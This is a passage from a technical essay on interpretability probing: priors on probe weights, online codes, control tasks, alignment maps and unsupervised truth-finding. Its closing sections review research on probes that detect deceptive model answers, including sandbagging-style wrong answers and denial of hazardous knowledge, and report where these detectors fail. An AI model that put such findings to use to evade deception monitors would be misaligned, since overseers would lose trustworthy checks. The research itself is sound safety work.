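$$w_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, z_i^2), \qquad p(z_i) \propto \frac{1}{|z_i|} .$$

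If training moves $z_i$ towards zero, all the weights leaving neuron $i$ also move towards zero, and the neuron stops affecting the output. When the neurons are the inputs to a probe, the prior favours representations that encode the probed property in a few coordinates.

Suppose a probe can recover a property from a 768-number vector by reading the first coordinate with a weight of 2. Rotating the vectors can spread the same information evenly over all 768 coordinates, and the probe then needs a weight of 0.072 on each. The sum of squared weights is 4 in both cases, so the two representations are equally simple under a Gaussian prior. Under a prior that prunes neurons, the probe can keep just one input in the first case but needs all 768 in the second. A researcher who asks whether single neurons stand for grammatical categories might want this difference to count, but it is irrelevant to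 whether a linear readout exists, because it depends only on the choice of coordinates.

| Prior on the probe's weights | Representations it favours | Does rescaling all the vectors matter? | Does rotating them matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Labels differ along directions of large variation | Yes | No |
| Nuclear norm | A few directions of large variation separate all the labels | Yes | No |
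| Neuron-pruning, with $p(z)$ as above | A few coordinates separate the labels | No | Yes |

The neuron-pruning prior avoids the rescaling problem because it has no preferred scale. Multiplying $z$ by 10 leaves $dz/z$ unchanged, so the prior treats weights of 2 and 20 alike. This scale invariance also makes the prior improper, so its code lengths contain an arbitrary constant for each neuron. The constants cancel when two probes start with the same number of neurons, as in a comparison of real with random labels at a fixed probe size. Comparing probes of different widths requires setting the constants by convention. Voita and Titov do not specify which of the available sparsity priors they used, so a reader can't tell whether this applies to their ten settings.

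### A prior that starts neutral

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a different measure and a principle for choosing its prior. They treat the probe as a Bayesian agent that learns from a dataset $d$ and then predicts the label $t$ of a new word, either with the representation $r$ or without it. Their Bayesian mutual information is the average improvement that the representation brings:

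$$I(R \to T \mid d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r, d)}{p(t \mid d)}\right] .$$

The average is over words and labels as they actually occur, but the probabilities inside the logarithm are the agent's own. The result is therefore negative when the agent would have predicted better by ignoring the representation. Pimentel and Cotterell plot this quantity against the amount of training data. The curve climbs quickly when the property is easy to extract from the representation.

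They argue that the agent should have no opinion in advance about how the representation relates to the task. Its predictions with and without the representation must therefore be identical before it sees any data, so every curve starts at zero. In their experiments, the agent begins with equal probability on every label in both cases. It uses a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with a width of 10, for the weights applied to the representation.

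This rules out priors that build in knowledge of the answer, such as one concentrated on weights that already solve the task, but it does not determine the prior's width. Consider a probe with two labels and one weight, which gives the first label the probability $1/(1+e^{-wh})$. Any prior symmetric around zero gives both labels a probability of one half before any data, so widths of 1, 10 and 100 are all neutral in the required sense. Suppose the agent sees one word with $h = 1$ and its label, then a second word with the same $h$. It gives the second word the same label with probability 59 percent if the prior's width is 1, 92 percent if it is 10 and 99 percent if it is 100. Pimentel and Cotterell want to measure how fast the agent learns, and the prior's width strongly affects this. Their experiments also replace the full posterior with its most probable set of weights, which raises the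 probability for width 10 from 92 to 97 percent.

More data weakens the prior's influence, but it also makes the measure less able to distinguish representations. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions, the curve converges to the true mutual information if the agent's family of models contains the true distribution. The argument about information at the start of this section implies that this limit is the same for almost any representation of the sentence. Their English part-of-speech curves begin to show this convergence, with the curve for random word vectors slowly approaching the one for fastText.

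Pimentel and Cotterell found that with little data on grammatical relations, the vectors from BERT and its relatives gave negative information, while fastText gave positive information throughout. They attribute the negative values to high-dimensional vectors combined with a weak prior, which let the agent overfit. If they are right, a narrower prior should reduce the effect and might change which representation looks easiest to use on small samples. They did not test this, because they always used a prior width of 10. Using the same width for vectors from different models also means that differences in scale could affect the comparison, although limiting the number of training steps may reduce this effect.

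### Whether probing research varies the prior

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, come closer than most to a direct check. They search for a part of BERT that already performs the task, setting some of its weights to zero and keeping the rest, instead of adding a new classifier with hidden layers. They describe the result with one bit for each on/off switch. The ordinary probe they compare it with has real-valued weights. Under a uniform prior, encoding each weight from a range $[a,b]$ to a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2((b-a)/\varepsilon)$ bits, so the total depends on the choice of range and precision.

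Cao and colleagues plotted the ordinary probe's complexity at both 1 and 32 bits per weight to show whether the choice mattered. Even at 1 bit per weight, the ordinary probe was less accurate than the subnetwork probe at every level of complexity. For parts of speech and sentence structure, the subnetwork probe did well with only 72 bits, whereas the ordinary probe's accuracy dropped sharply below about 20,000. Each of the 72 bits is a switch for one weight matrix. The count excludes the final classification layer, which both probes train, and BERT's own weights, which the code treats as known to the receiver. Treating BERT as known makes sense when the question is what BERT already contains, but that assumption is as much a part of the prior as the number of bits per weight.

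Most work since 2025 does not state a prior over weights. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses online codes to study features of speech sounds, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses them to study gender, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses them to study Chronos, a time-series model. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) calls description length "a Bayesian-inspired framework" and explains the variational code with its prior, but then takes a shorter online code to mean that a property is more naturally encoded. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two codes in the same way.

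An online code has no explicit weight prior to vary, so these measurements can't show how much Voita and Titov's variational results would change under a different prior. The researcher still chooses the probe's learning algorithm, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code's length depends on that algorithm and not on any penalty for model complexity.

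## Do complexity measures with no stated prior avoid the problem?

Because of the problem with priors, Pimentel and colleagues also measured complexity without one. They shuffled the labels among all the words in the training text, trained the probe on them, and recorded how many of these shuffled labels it got right. Shuffling destroys any connection between words and labels, so a probe that gets many right must have memorised them and counts as complex.

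Selectivity and online codes, two other common measures, don't need a stated prior either. But with all three measures, the analyst still has to choose which probes to train, which random task to compare against, or which learning algorithm to use, and that choice can change which representation looks simplest.

### Memorising shuffled labels

Pimentel and colleagues drew 50 probe designs at random for each combination of language, representation and task. The languages were Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. The designs had up to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer, and varying amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising. They measured each design's accuracy on the real labels and used its accuracy on the shuffled labels as its complexity.

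A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe for the same representation is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it is the Pareto hypervolume. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and representation A has two Pareto optimal probes, with accuracy 0.6 at complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.8 at complexity 0.5. Its hypervolume is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. Representation B has one, with accuracy 0.68 at complexity 0.1. Its hypervolume is $0.68 \times 0.9 \approx 0.61$, so B ranks higher.

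If complexity has no upper limit, the area is infinite and the analyst must set a cap. Raising the cap in this example from 1 to 2, and dividing the areas by 2, gives A 0.69 and B 0.65, so A now scores higher. Pimentel and colleagues raised their nuclear-norm cap from 400 to 700 for parsing. Label shuffling removes this arbitrary choice because accuracy on shuffled labels can't exceed 100 percent. Pimentel and colleagues also advise publishing the curves alongside the areas.

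They then moved to a harder task, dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. These are the hypervolumes with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity:

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
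| Random word vectors | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| One-hot code | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

BERT leads clearly in four languages, as most researchers would expect of a model that uses context. The harder task explains much of this lead, since BERT had no such lead on parts of speech under the same measure. The choice of measure also matters, because under the nuclear norm the simplest parsers still did best with the one-hot code.

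Label shuffling, like rank, reverses some of the nuclear norm's rankings. For Marathi parts of speech, BERT beats fastText under the nuclear norm (0.80 to 0.78) but loses with shuffled labels (0.50 to 0.57). One possible reason is that BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, so a flexible probe can memorise a different label for each. FastText gives every occurrence the same vector, so if a word occurs 100 times and its most common shuffled label occurs 30 times, no probe can get more than 30 right. The same probe design can therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT, whatever the real labels are.

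A researcher could rig this measure by using a probe with fixed weights that already solve the task. The probe would look extremely simple because it would be accurate on the real labels but unable to memorise shuffled ones. This is the same trick as the one-bit codeword, except that the answer is stored in the probe instead of the codebook. Few readers would accept such a probe, but ordinary choices such as shorter training also limit memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of probes may reflect assumptions about the data.

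### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used, with one random label for each distinct word. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, both measured on text outside the training set. On the first layer of ELMo above the embeddings, they found:

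| Probe | Parts of speech (percent) | Control task (percent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes label parts of speech about equally well but differ greatly in how well they memorise. Hewitt and Liang recommend selective probes because their accuracy is more likely to reflect the representation.

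Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can change which one looks better. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe relies on them less. The first layer does better on Voita and Titov's code lengths. The two measures disagree partly because selectivity can rise when words become harder to identify from a representation, even if parts of speech become no easier to identify.

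The result also depends on how the researcher designs the random task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew each word's label from the distribution of the 45 real tags. For dependency edges, the possible answers depend on the length of the sentence, so they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 percent on this control task and 92.3 percent on the real one, a selectivity of −0.7. Learning one of three rules for each word may be easier than learning one of 45 tags, so the low selectivity doesn't show that ELMo encodes dependencies worse than parts of speech.

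Selectivity also depends on the amount of training text. A probe can only guess the random label of a word it has never seen, so training on less text lowers the best possible control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that using less text raised selectivity for parts of speech, with little loss of accuracy on the real task.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting probe scored 74.48 percent on the control task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe can't use the representation to predict random labels. A probe must identify a word from its vector before it can recall the word's random label.

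Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reveals structure and one that learns the task. They recommend the most accurate probe available and replace the random task with a control function, which removes something from the representation while leaving the real labels alone. For example, it might keep the word's identity and discard its context. The gain is then

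$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the label $T$ that remains given the representation $R$, and $c(R)$ is the reduced version. On parts of speech, BERT had a positive estimated gain over the controls in only five of eleven languages. The analyst must still choose $c$, and since the true uncertainties are unknown, probes have to estimate both terms.

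Researchers still use selectivity widely, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it carefully. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning recovers the answer. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so the paper uses two controls. One gives every state at a given position the same random label, which tests whether the probe does more than detect position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell those states apart. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on. Using two controls makes clear which alternative explanation each one tests, though researchers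 still have to choose the controls.

### How an online code works

An online code measures how quickly a probe learns. The sender and receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels.

1. They agree on the probe's architecture, learning algorithm and random seed, and on when to retrain it.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels at a flat rate of $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.
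3. Both train a probe on that block. They get identical weights because they share the seed and the algorithm, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block.
4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they continue in this way until the last block.

If the blocks end at words $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and $p_j$ is the probe trained on the first $t_j$ words, the total length is

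$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_j(y_i \mid h_i).$$

The sender never transmits weights. A representation gets a short code if a probe can predict the labels well after seeing only a few of them.

Voita and Titov first trained on 0.1 percent of their 950,000 words and roughly doubled the amount each time. The labels for these first 950 words take about 5,200 bits. In total, the real labels took 173,000 bits on ELMo's embedding layer, 96,000 on the first layer above it, and 115,000 on the second. The random labels took 302,000, 515,000, and 717,000 bits on the same three layers.

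These results are robust to changes in the probe. Across ten probe sizes, the code for the real labels was always shorter on the first layer (87,000 to 96,000 bits) than on the second (107,000 to 116,000 bits). Which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but the code lengths stayed well separated. The code length for random labels on the embedding layer varied more, from 275,000 to 438,000 bits.

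Voita and Titov used the same block schedule throughout. If the first block had contained 1 percent of the words (9,500), it would have taken 52,000 bits to encode on every layer, hiding any difference in how quickly probes learn from those words.

The order of the data can matter too. Suppose a sender transmits the first five tosses of the coin at one bit each, estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), and uses that estimate for the last five. The code takes 11.3 bits if the eight heads come first and 9.0 bits if the two tails come first, compared with 10 bits for the fair coin. Random shuffling makes such extremes unlikely in a large dataset, but a text sorted by topic could have a similar problem.

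### The first predictions carry the prior

Updating the estimate after every toss gives 8.95 bits in either order, exactly the code length from the evidence under a uniform prior. The reason is the chain rule of probability:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = p(y_1)\, p(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

For a Bayesian learner, each factor is its prediction for the next label, averaged over its current posterior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the code lengths of the successive predictions add up to $-\log_2 p(D)$. Blier and Ollivier note that any strategy for predicting the next label also defines a probability for the whole dataset.

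The prior has most of its effect on the early predictions. The perverse prior from earlier gives heads a low probability, which adds 10 bits to the code for the ten tosses. If the heads come first, the first four tosses account for 9.8 of those bits. By then the data have mostly outweighed the prior, so the later predictions are close to those made from the uniform prior.

Sending the first block of labels at a flat rate skips some of the predictions that depend most on the prior, but not all of them. Voita and Titov's default probe has about two million weights, which 950 labelled words can't determine, so how it labels the next 950 words depends heavily on its architecture, initial weights and training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) accordingly treats the learning algorithm as prior knowledge that the sender and receiver share.

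### The prior inside an architecture and an optimiser

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured such a prior directly. Their networks take seven bits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The frequencies define a prior over functions before training, and it strongly favours functions whose list of outputs compresses well.

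The width of the distribution of initial weights can change this prior. In networks with tanh units, increasing this width from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions, and the trained networks made more errors on simple targets. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the width made little difference. Mingard and colleagues also found that training by gradient descent reaches each function about as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts. Voita and Titov's probes use ReLU units, so the width of their initial weights may matter little, though the experiments above used much smaller problems.

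The length of training can act like the width of a prior. Consider a linear model with one weight, whose loss has curvature $s$. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes $t$ steps of size $\eta$, which moves the weight a fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^t$ of the way to its best-fitting value. Training to the end with a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ gives the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. The two agree when

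$$\lambda = \frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t} - 1} .$$

With $s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the equivalent penalty is 0.58 after 100 steps and 0.0066 after 500. A quadratic penalty $\lambda$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior with width proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so training five times as long has the same effect on the fitted weight as making the prior about nine times as wide.

Scale is a problem here too. Dividing a representation by 10 divides $s$ by 100. After 500 steps, the weight has moved 99 percent of the way to its final value for the original representation, but only 5 percent for the smaller one. Voita and Titov's optimiser, Adam, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients, which should reduce this effect but might not remove it, because the smaller representation needs a weight ten times as large.

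Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to recover such hidden penalties from trained networks. If training stops where the loss still has a slope, they assume that a penalty with the opposite slope balances it, and they solve for the penalty's strength. In linear regression, the method recovers the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. It works less well for dropout. A quadratic penalty explained only a small part of the remaining slope, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout didn't reproduce the original test performance. So an analyst can write down the prior implied by a training method only in some cases.

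Yang and colleagues connect the online code to an implicit prior over weights. From the code's length, they subtract the number of bits the final trained network would need to encode the same labels. On average, the remainder is at least the description length of the trained weights under the implicit prior, which is the distribution of weights the training algorithm would produce as the labels vary. Their proof assumes a condition on the fit that they can't check directly. Across 540 image classifiers, the remainder had a correlation of 0.92 with how much worse the network did on new images than on its training images. The online code seems to measure something useful, even though nobody can write down its implicit prior.

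### Are the hidden choices easier to manipulate?

There is a good case that measures with no stated prior are harder to manipulate. A prior can favour any weight matrix with a one-line formula, while standard architectures and optimisers were not built around a particular probing result. Mingard and colleagues could weaken their networks' preference for simple functions but couldn't strengthen it much. Trying many ordinary settings also gives a researcher little advantage that the code length can't account for. If they try 1,000 learning algorithms and report the shortest code, naming the chosen algorithm takes only 10 more bits. To rig the result by much more, they would need an unusual setting, such as initial weights that already solve the task.

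But this accounting only covers a single code length. A comparison can still be unfair if the researcher tunes the settings for one representation and uses the defaults for the other. This is easier to miss than an unusual prior, because papers present learning rates and stopping rules as technical details rather than assumptions about simplicity. It is also harder to check, because a reader can work out the effect of changing a Gaussian prior's width from 1 to 10, but usually has to train the probes again to see the effect of a different stopping rule.

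Hidden choices therefore make it harder to produce an extreme result but easier to produce a small one, even by accident. Changing the probe's size changed the length of Voita and Titov's codes for real parts of speech by up to about 10 percent on the first two layers. That is too little to reverse their comparison of the trained ELMo with the random copy, whose online codes for parts of speech are 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively. For the names of people and places, however, the online codes for ELMo's first and second layers are 27,000 and 26,000 bits, a difference that could easily come from the choice of learner.

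## Does a simple probe show what the model itself represents?

A short code for parts of speech shows that a probe can read them easily from ELMo's vectors, but ELMo might not use them. The weakest claim a researcher might make is that the information is present, meaning that some function can recover it from the vectors. A researcher who claims that it is simple to extract needs a prior over those functions, and one who claims that the network uses it needs evidence about later layers, which a probe doesn't examine.

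A probe can easily extract information that the model never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron to a middle layer. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. No later part of the model uses this value, so the copy produces exactly the same text as the original. Yet a linear probe needs only one non-zero weight to recover the gender, so gender looks simple under any of the usual priors. Scaling up the neuron's values would make gender look even simpler under a Gaussian prior, without changing the text.

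### A restriction on the probe is a prior

Allowing only linear probes amounts to a prior that gives every non-linear function zero probability. A penalty on the weights then ranks the linear functions. Without the restriction or the penalty, every probe that gets the labels right counts equally, and a probe's success shows only that the information is present.

Restricting a probe to be linear can change where in a network a property seems to arise. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probes networks that process measurements such as weather records, looking for properties such as how much a series fluctuates. Probes with a hidden layer scored 91 to 99 percent on the first representation, and their scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in later layers, but linear probes improved at the feed-forward layer. According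 to the paper, a flexible probe can undo the first layer, recover the raw measurements and calculate the property itself. The paper favors linear probes because the network's output heads are also linear, so a linear probe tests whether the property is in a form those heads can read.

A similar argument applies to the rest of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each attention or feed-forward layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, usually after rescaling it, so a single neuron in the next layer can compute the same weighted sum as a linear probe. The evidence so far also favours linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case where a pretrained large language model uses a non-linear form to store a variable that affects its output, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do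 so. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, so they could have missed such cases.

The argument shows what information the next layer could use, but the layer may not use all of it. The inert gender neuron, for example, passes the test perfectly although it has no effect on the output. The next layer can also use information that a linear probe misses, because a feed-forward layer has a non-linear step between two matrices, like a probe with one hidden layer. Suppose two neurons each hold +1 or −1, and the network's answer depends on whether they have the same value. A feed-forward layer can compute this exactly, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

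Even when the network does use a property that a linear probe reads, the probe's weights may point in a misleading direction. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction in which one would have to move a representation to change its class. For example, let $y$ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, let $c$ be some other feature, and let the representation be

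$$h = (y + c,\; c).$$

A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ returns exactly $y$. Changing a false sentence to a true one adds $(2, 0)$ to the representation. Adding the probe's own weights, $(1, -1)$, also raises the probe's output from −1 to +1, but it lowers $c$ by 1. A researcher who edits the representation along the probe's weights therefore changes both $y$ and $c$.

### Testing use by changing the representation

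Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by editing the representation and checking how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the source's representation into the base run, and let the network finish. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which requires carrying a 1 into the tens, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the copied part is where the network stores the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

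The network may spread the carry over many neurons, so the researcher first applies an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that gives the representation new coordinates. The researcher then swaps one or more of them and applies the inverse map. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to make the outputs after such swaps agree with a hypothesised algorithm. The score is the percentage of swaps on held-out inputs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A high score is supposed to show that the network implements the algorithm. But the map is also trained, so the researcher again has to decide which functions to allow.

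### Without a restriction, almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, one can match a network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs have different representations at every layer.
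- At every layer, each possible output has some representation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to mirror the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different representations. The assumption that the model can reach every output can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, though it seems to hold in practice.

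Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own representation, so the map can identify the input and determine each value the algorithm would have computed from it. After a swap, the inverse map can supply a representation that makes the remaining layers produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps even for networks that can't do the task. One task is to name the recipient in a sentence. After a text that introduces Juana and Kristi, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a neural network as the alignment map, the score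 was 100 percent even for models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing about names or giving, so the solution must have come from the map. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, non-linear maps scored over 80 percent on random networks. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were harder to find in the last layer, but this pattern disappeared with non-linear maps.

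An ordinary test on new sentences doesn't expose these maps, because they generalise to new sentences containing familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the score was low. This check is useful but doesn't settle which maps to allow. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, the test no longer distinguishes one network from another. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two problems. They lean towards linear maps here because the linear scores followed the model's own performance more closely, but admit they can't justify this intuition formally.

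### Linear maps can also mislead

The model with the inert gender neuron shows how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. We can describe its representation by two numbers, $(g, v)$, where $g$ is the inert neuron. The model does use $v$, and writes a plural verb when $v$ is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so we can set $v$ to −0.5 for each, which makes their representations $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ respectively.

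Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and swap the one that runs along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two representations differ by $\sqrt2$ in that coordinate, so copying the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

$$(-1,\, -0.5) + (1,\, 1) = (0,\; 0.5).$$

Since $v$ is now positive, the model outputs "the man are". Gender appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The map has combined a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with one that only affects the output. Sutter and colleagues (2026) call the result a parasite feature.

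In this example, a rotation can raise $v$ by at most 1, half the distance between the two values of $g$. If $v$ were −2, every rotation would fail, but a linear map that also stretches the coordinates could raise $v$ by any amount. A small increase in the map's freedom can therefore determine whether it succeeds.

The paper finds the same thing in a trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 99.1 percent of two-digit additions correctly. Earlier work had failed to locate the carry with rotations. When the researchers added a general linear map on just two coordinates after a rotation, the swaps changed the tens digit much more reliably. However, deleting the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered accuracy only to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after deleting random two-dimensional subspaces. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a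 carry, so a model that could no longer represent the carry should have made far more mistakes.

The deletion result isn't conclusive by itself, because the drop is larger than the random deletions typically caused (their standard deviation was 0.13 points) and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps that used the same distinction between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. A carry always adds 10, so this strongly suggests that the maps created the link between the carry and the answer. The swaps showed that one can control the answer from that subspace, while the deletion tested whether the model normally needs it.

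### Looking for truth without labels

The choice among possible probes matters even more when there are no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model takes to be true without relying on its statements or on human judgements. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average representation of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. It then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

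$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2 .$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second pushes at least one of the probabilities towards zero, which rules out answering one half for everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option appeared equally often, averaged 67.2 percent, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7 percent. When the prompt included wrong answers to earlier questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few features other than truth are likely to satisfy this kind of consistency.

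Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it. Choose any feature $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe return $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The loss is then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0 ,$$

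because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. No probe can do better, so the objective can't distinguish truth from the number of letters.

The proof allows any function as a probe, but a linear probe can't express every feature. Which of the expressible features it learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the tendency of the prompt, the model's representations and the training method to favour some solutions over others. In Bayesian terms, the objective acts as the likelihood, so when every candidate scores equally on it, the choice depends only on the prior.

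Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes trained without labels fell to 50 percent accuracy at judging whether a review was positive, and many learned to tell Banana from Shed perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer in the prompt. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was present, but the probes trained without labels didn't pick it up.

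Schouten and Bloem explain that the method finds prominent features because, when the length of the probe's weight vector is fixed, getting probabilities near 0 or 1 requires pointing it in a direction where the representations vary a lot. On three simple datasets, probes trained only on the second term of the loss were 96 to 100 percent accurate, compared with 64 to 70 percent for those trained only on the consistency term. Most of the success therefore came from favoring directions with large variation, which a Gaussian prior on the weights also does. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the variation in each direction. This has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the probe's random starting weights, and accuracy is about the same. It still requires pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether they are true.

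Later attempts have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failures to the same preference for prominent features, and proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried this in some of their tests and didn't think it changed their conclusions. They asked a range of methods to identify correct solutions to maths problems, and added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods followed political leaning even when the prompt asked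 whether the statement was factually correct.

Some newer methods make the prior explicit. They search for a set of answers with high joint probability under the pretrained model, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets as minimising description length with the model itself as the prior. It argues that no better prior is available in practice, since pretraining used the largest available sample of data. But this prior can make a rule that is short in English very hard to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), one such method did no better than guessing when the task was to prefer poems that mention the sun, a rule unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

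### Do linear and non-linear lie detectors disagree?

Studies of deception offer a direct comparison between kinds of probe. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained linear probes and quadratic probes, which can also use products of pairs of coordinates, and tested them on four kinds of lie that they hadn't seen in training. The scores are the probability that a probe rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and a lower score means that the probe tends to get the order backwards. These are the results from about two-thirds of the way through each model:

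| Type of lie | Mistral, linear | Mistral, quadratic | Gemma, linear | Gemma, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity on instruction | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

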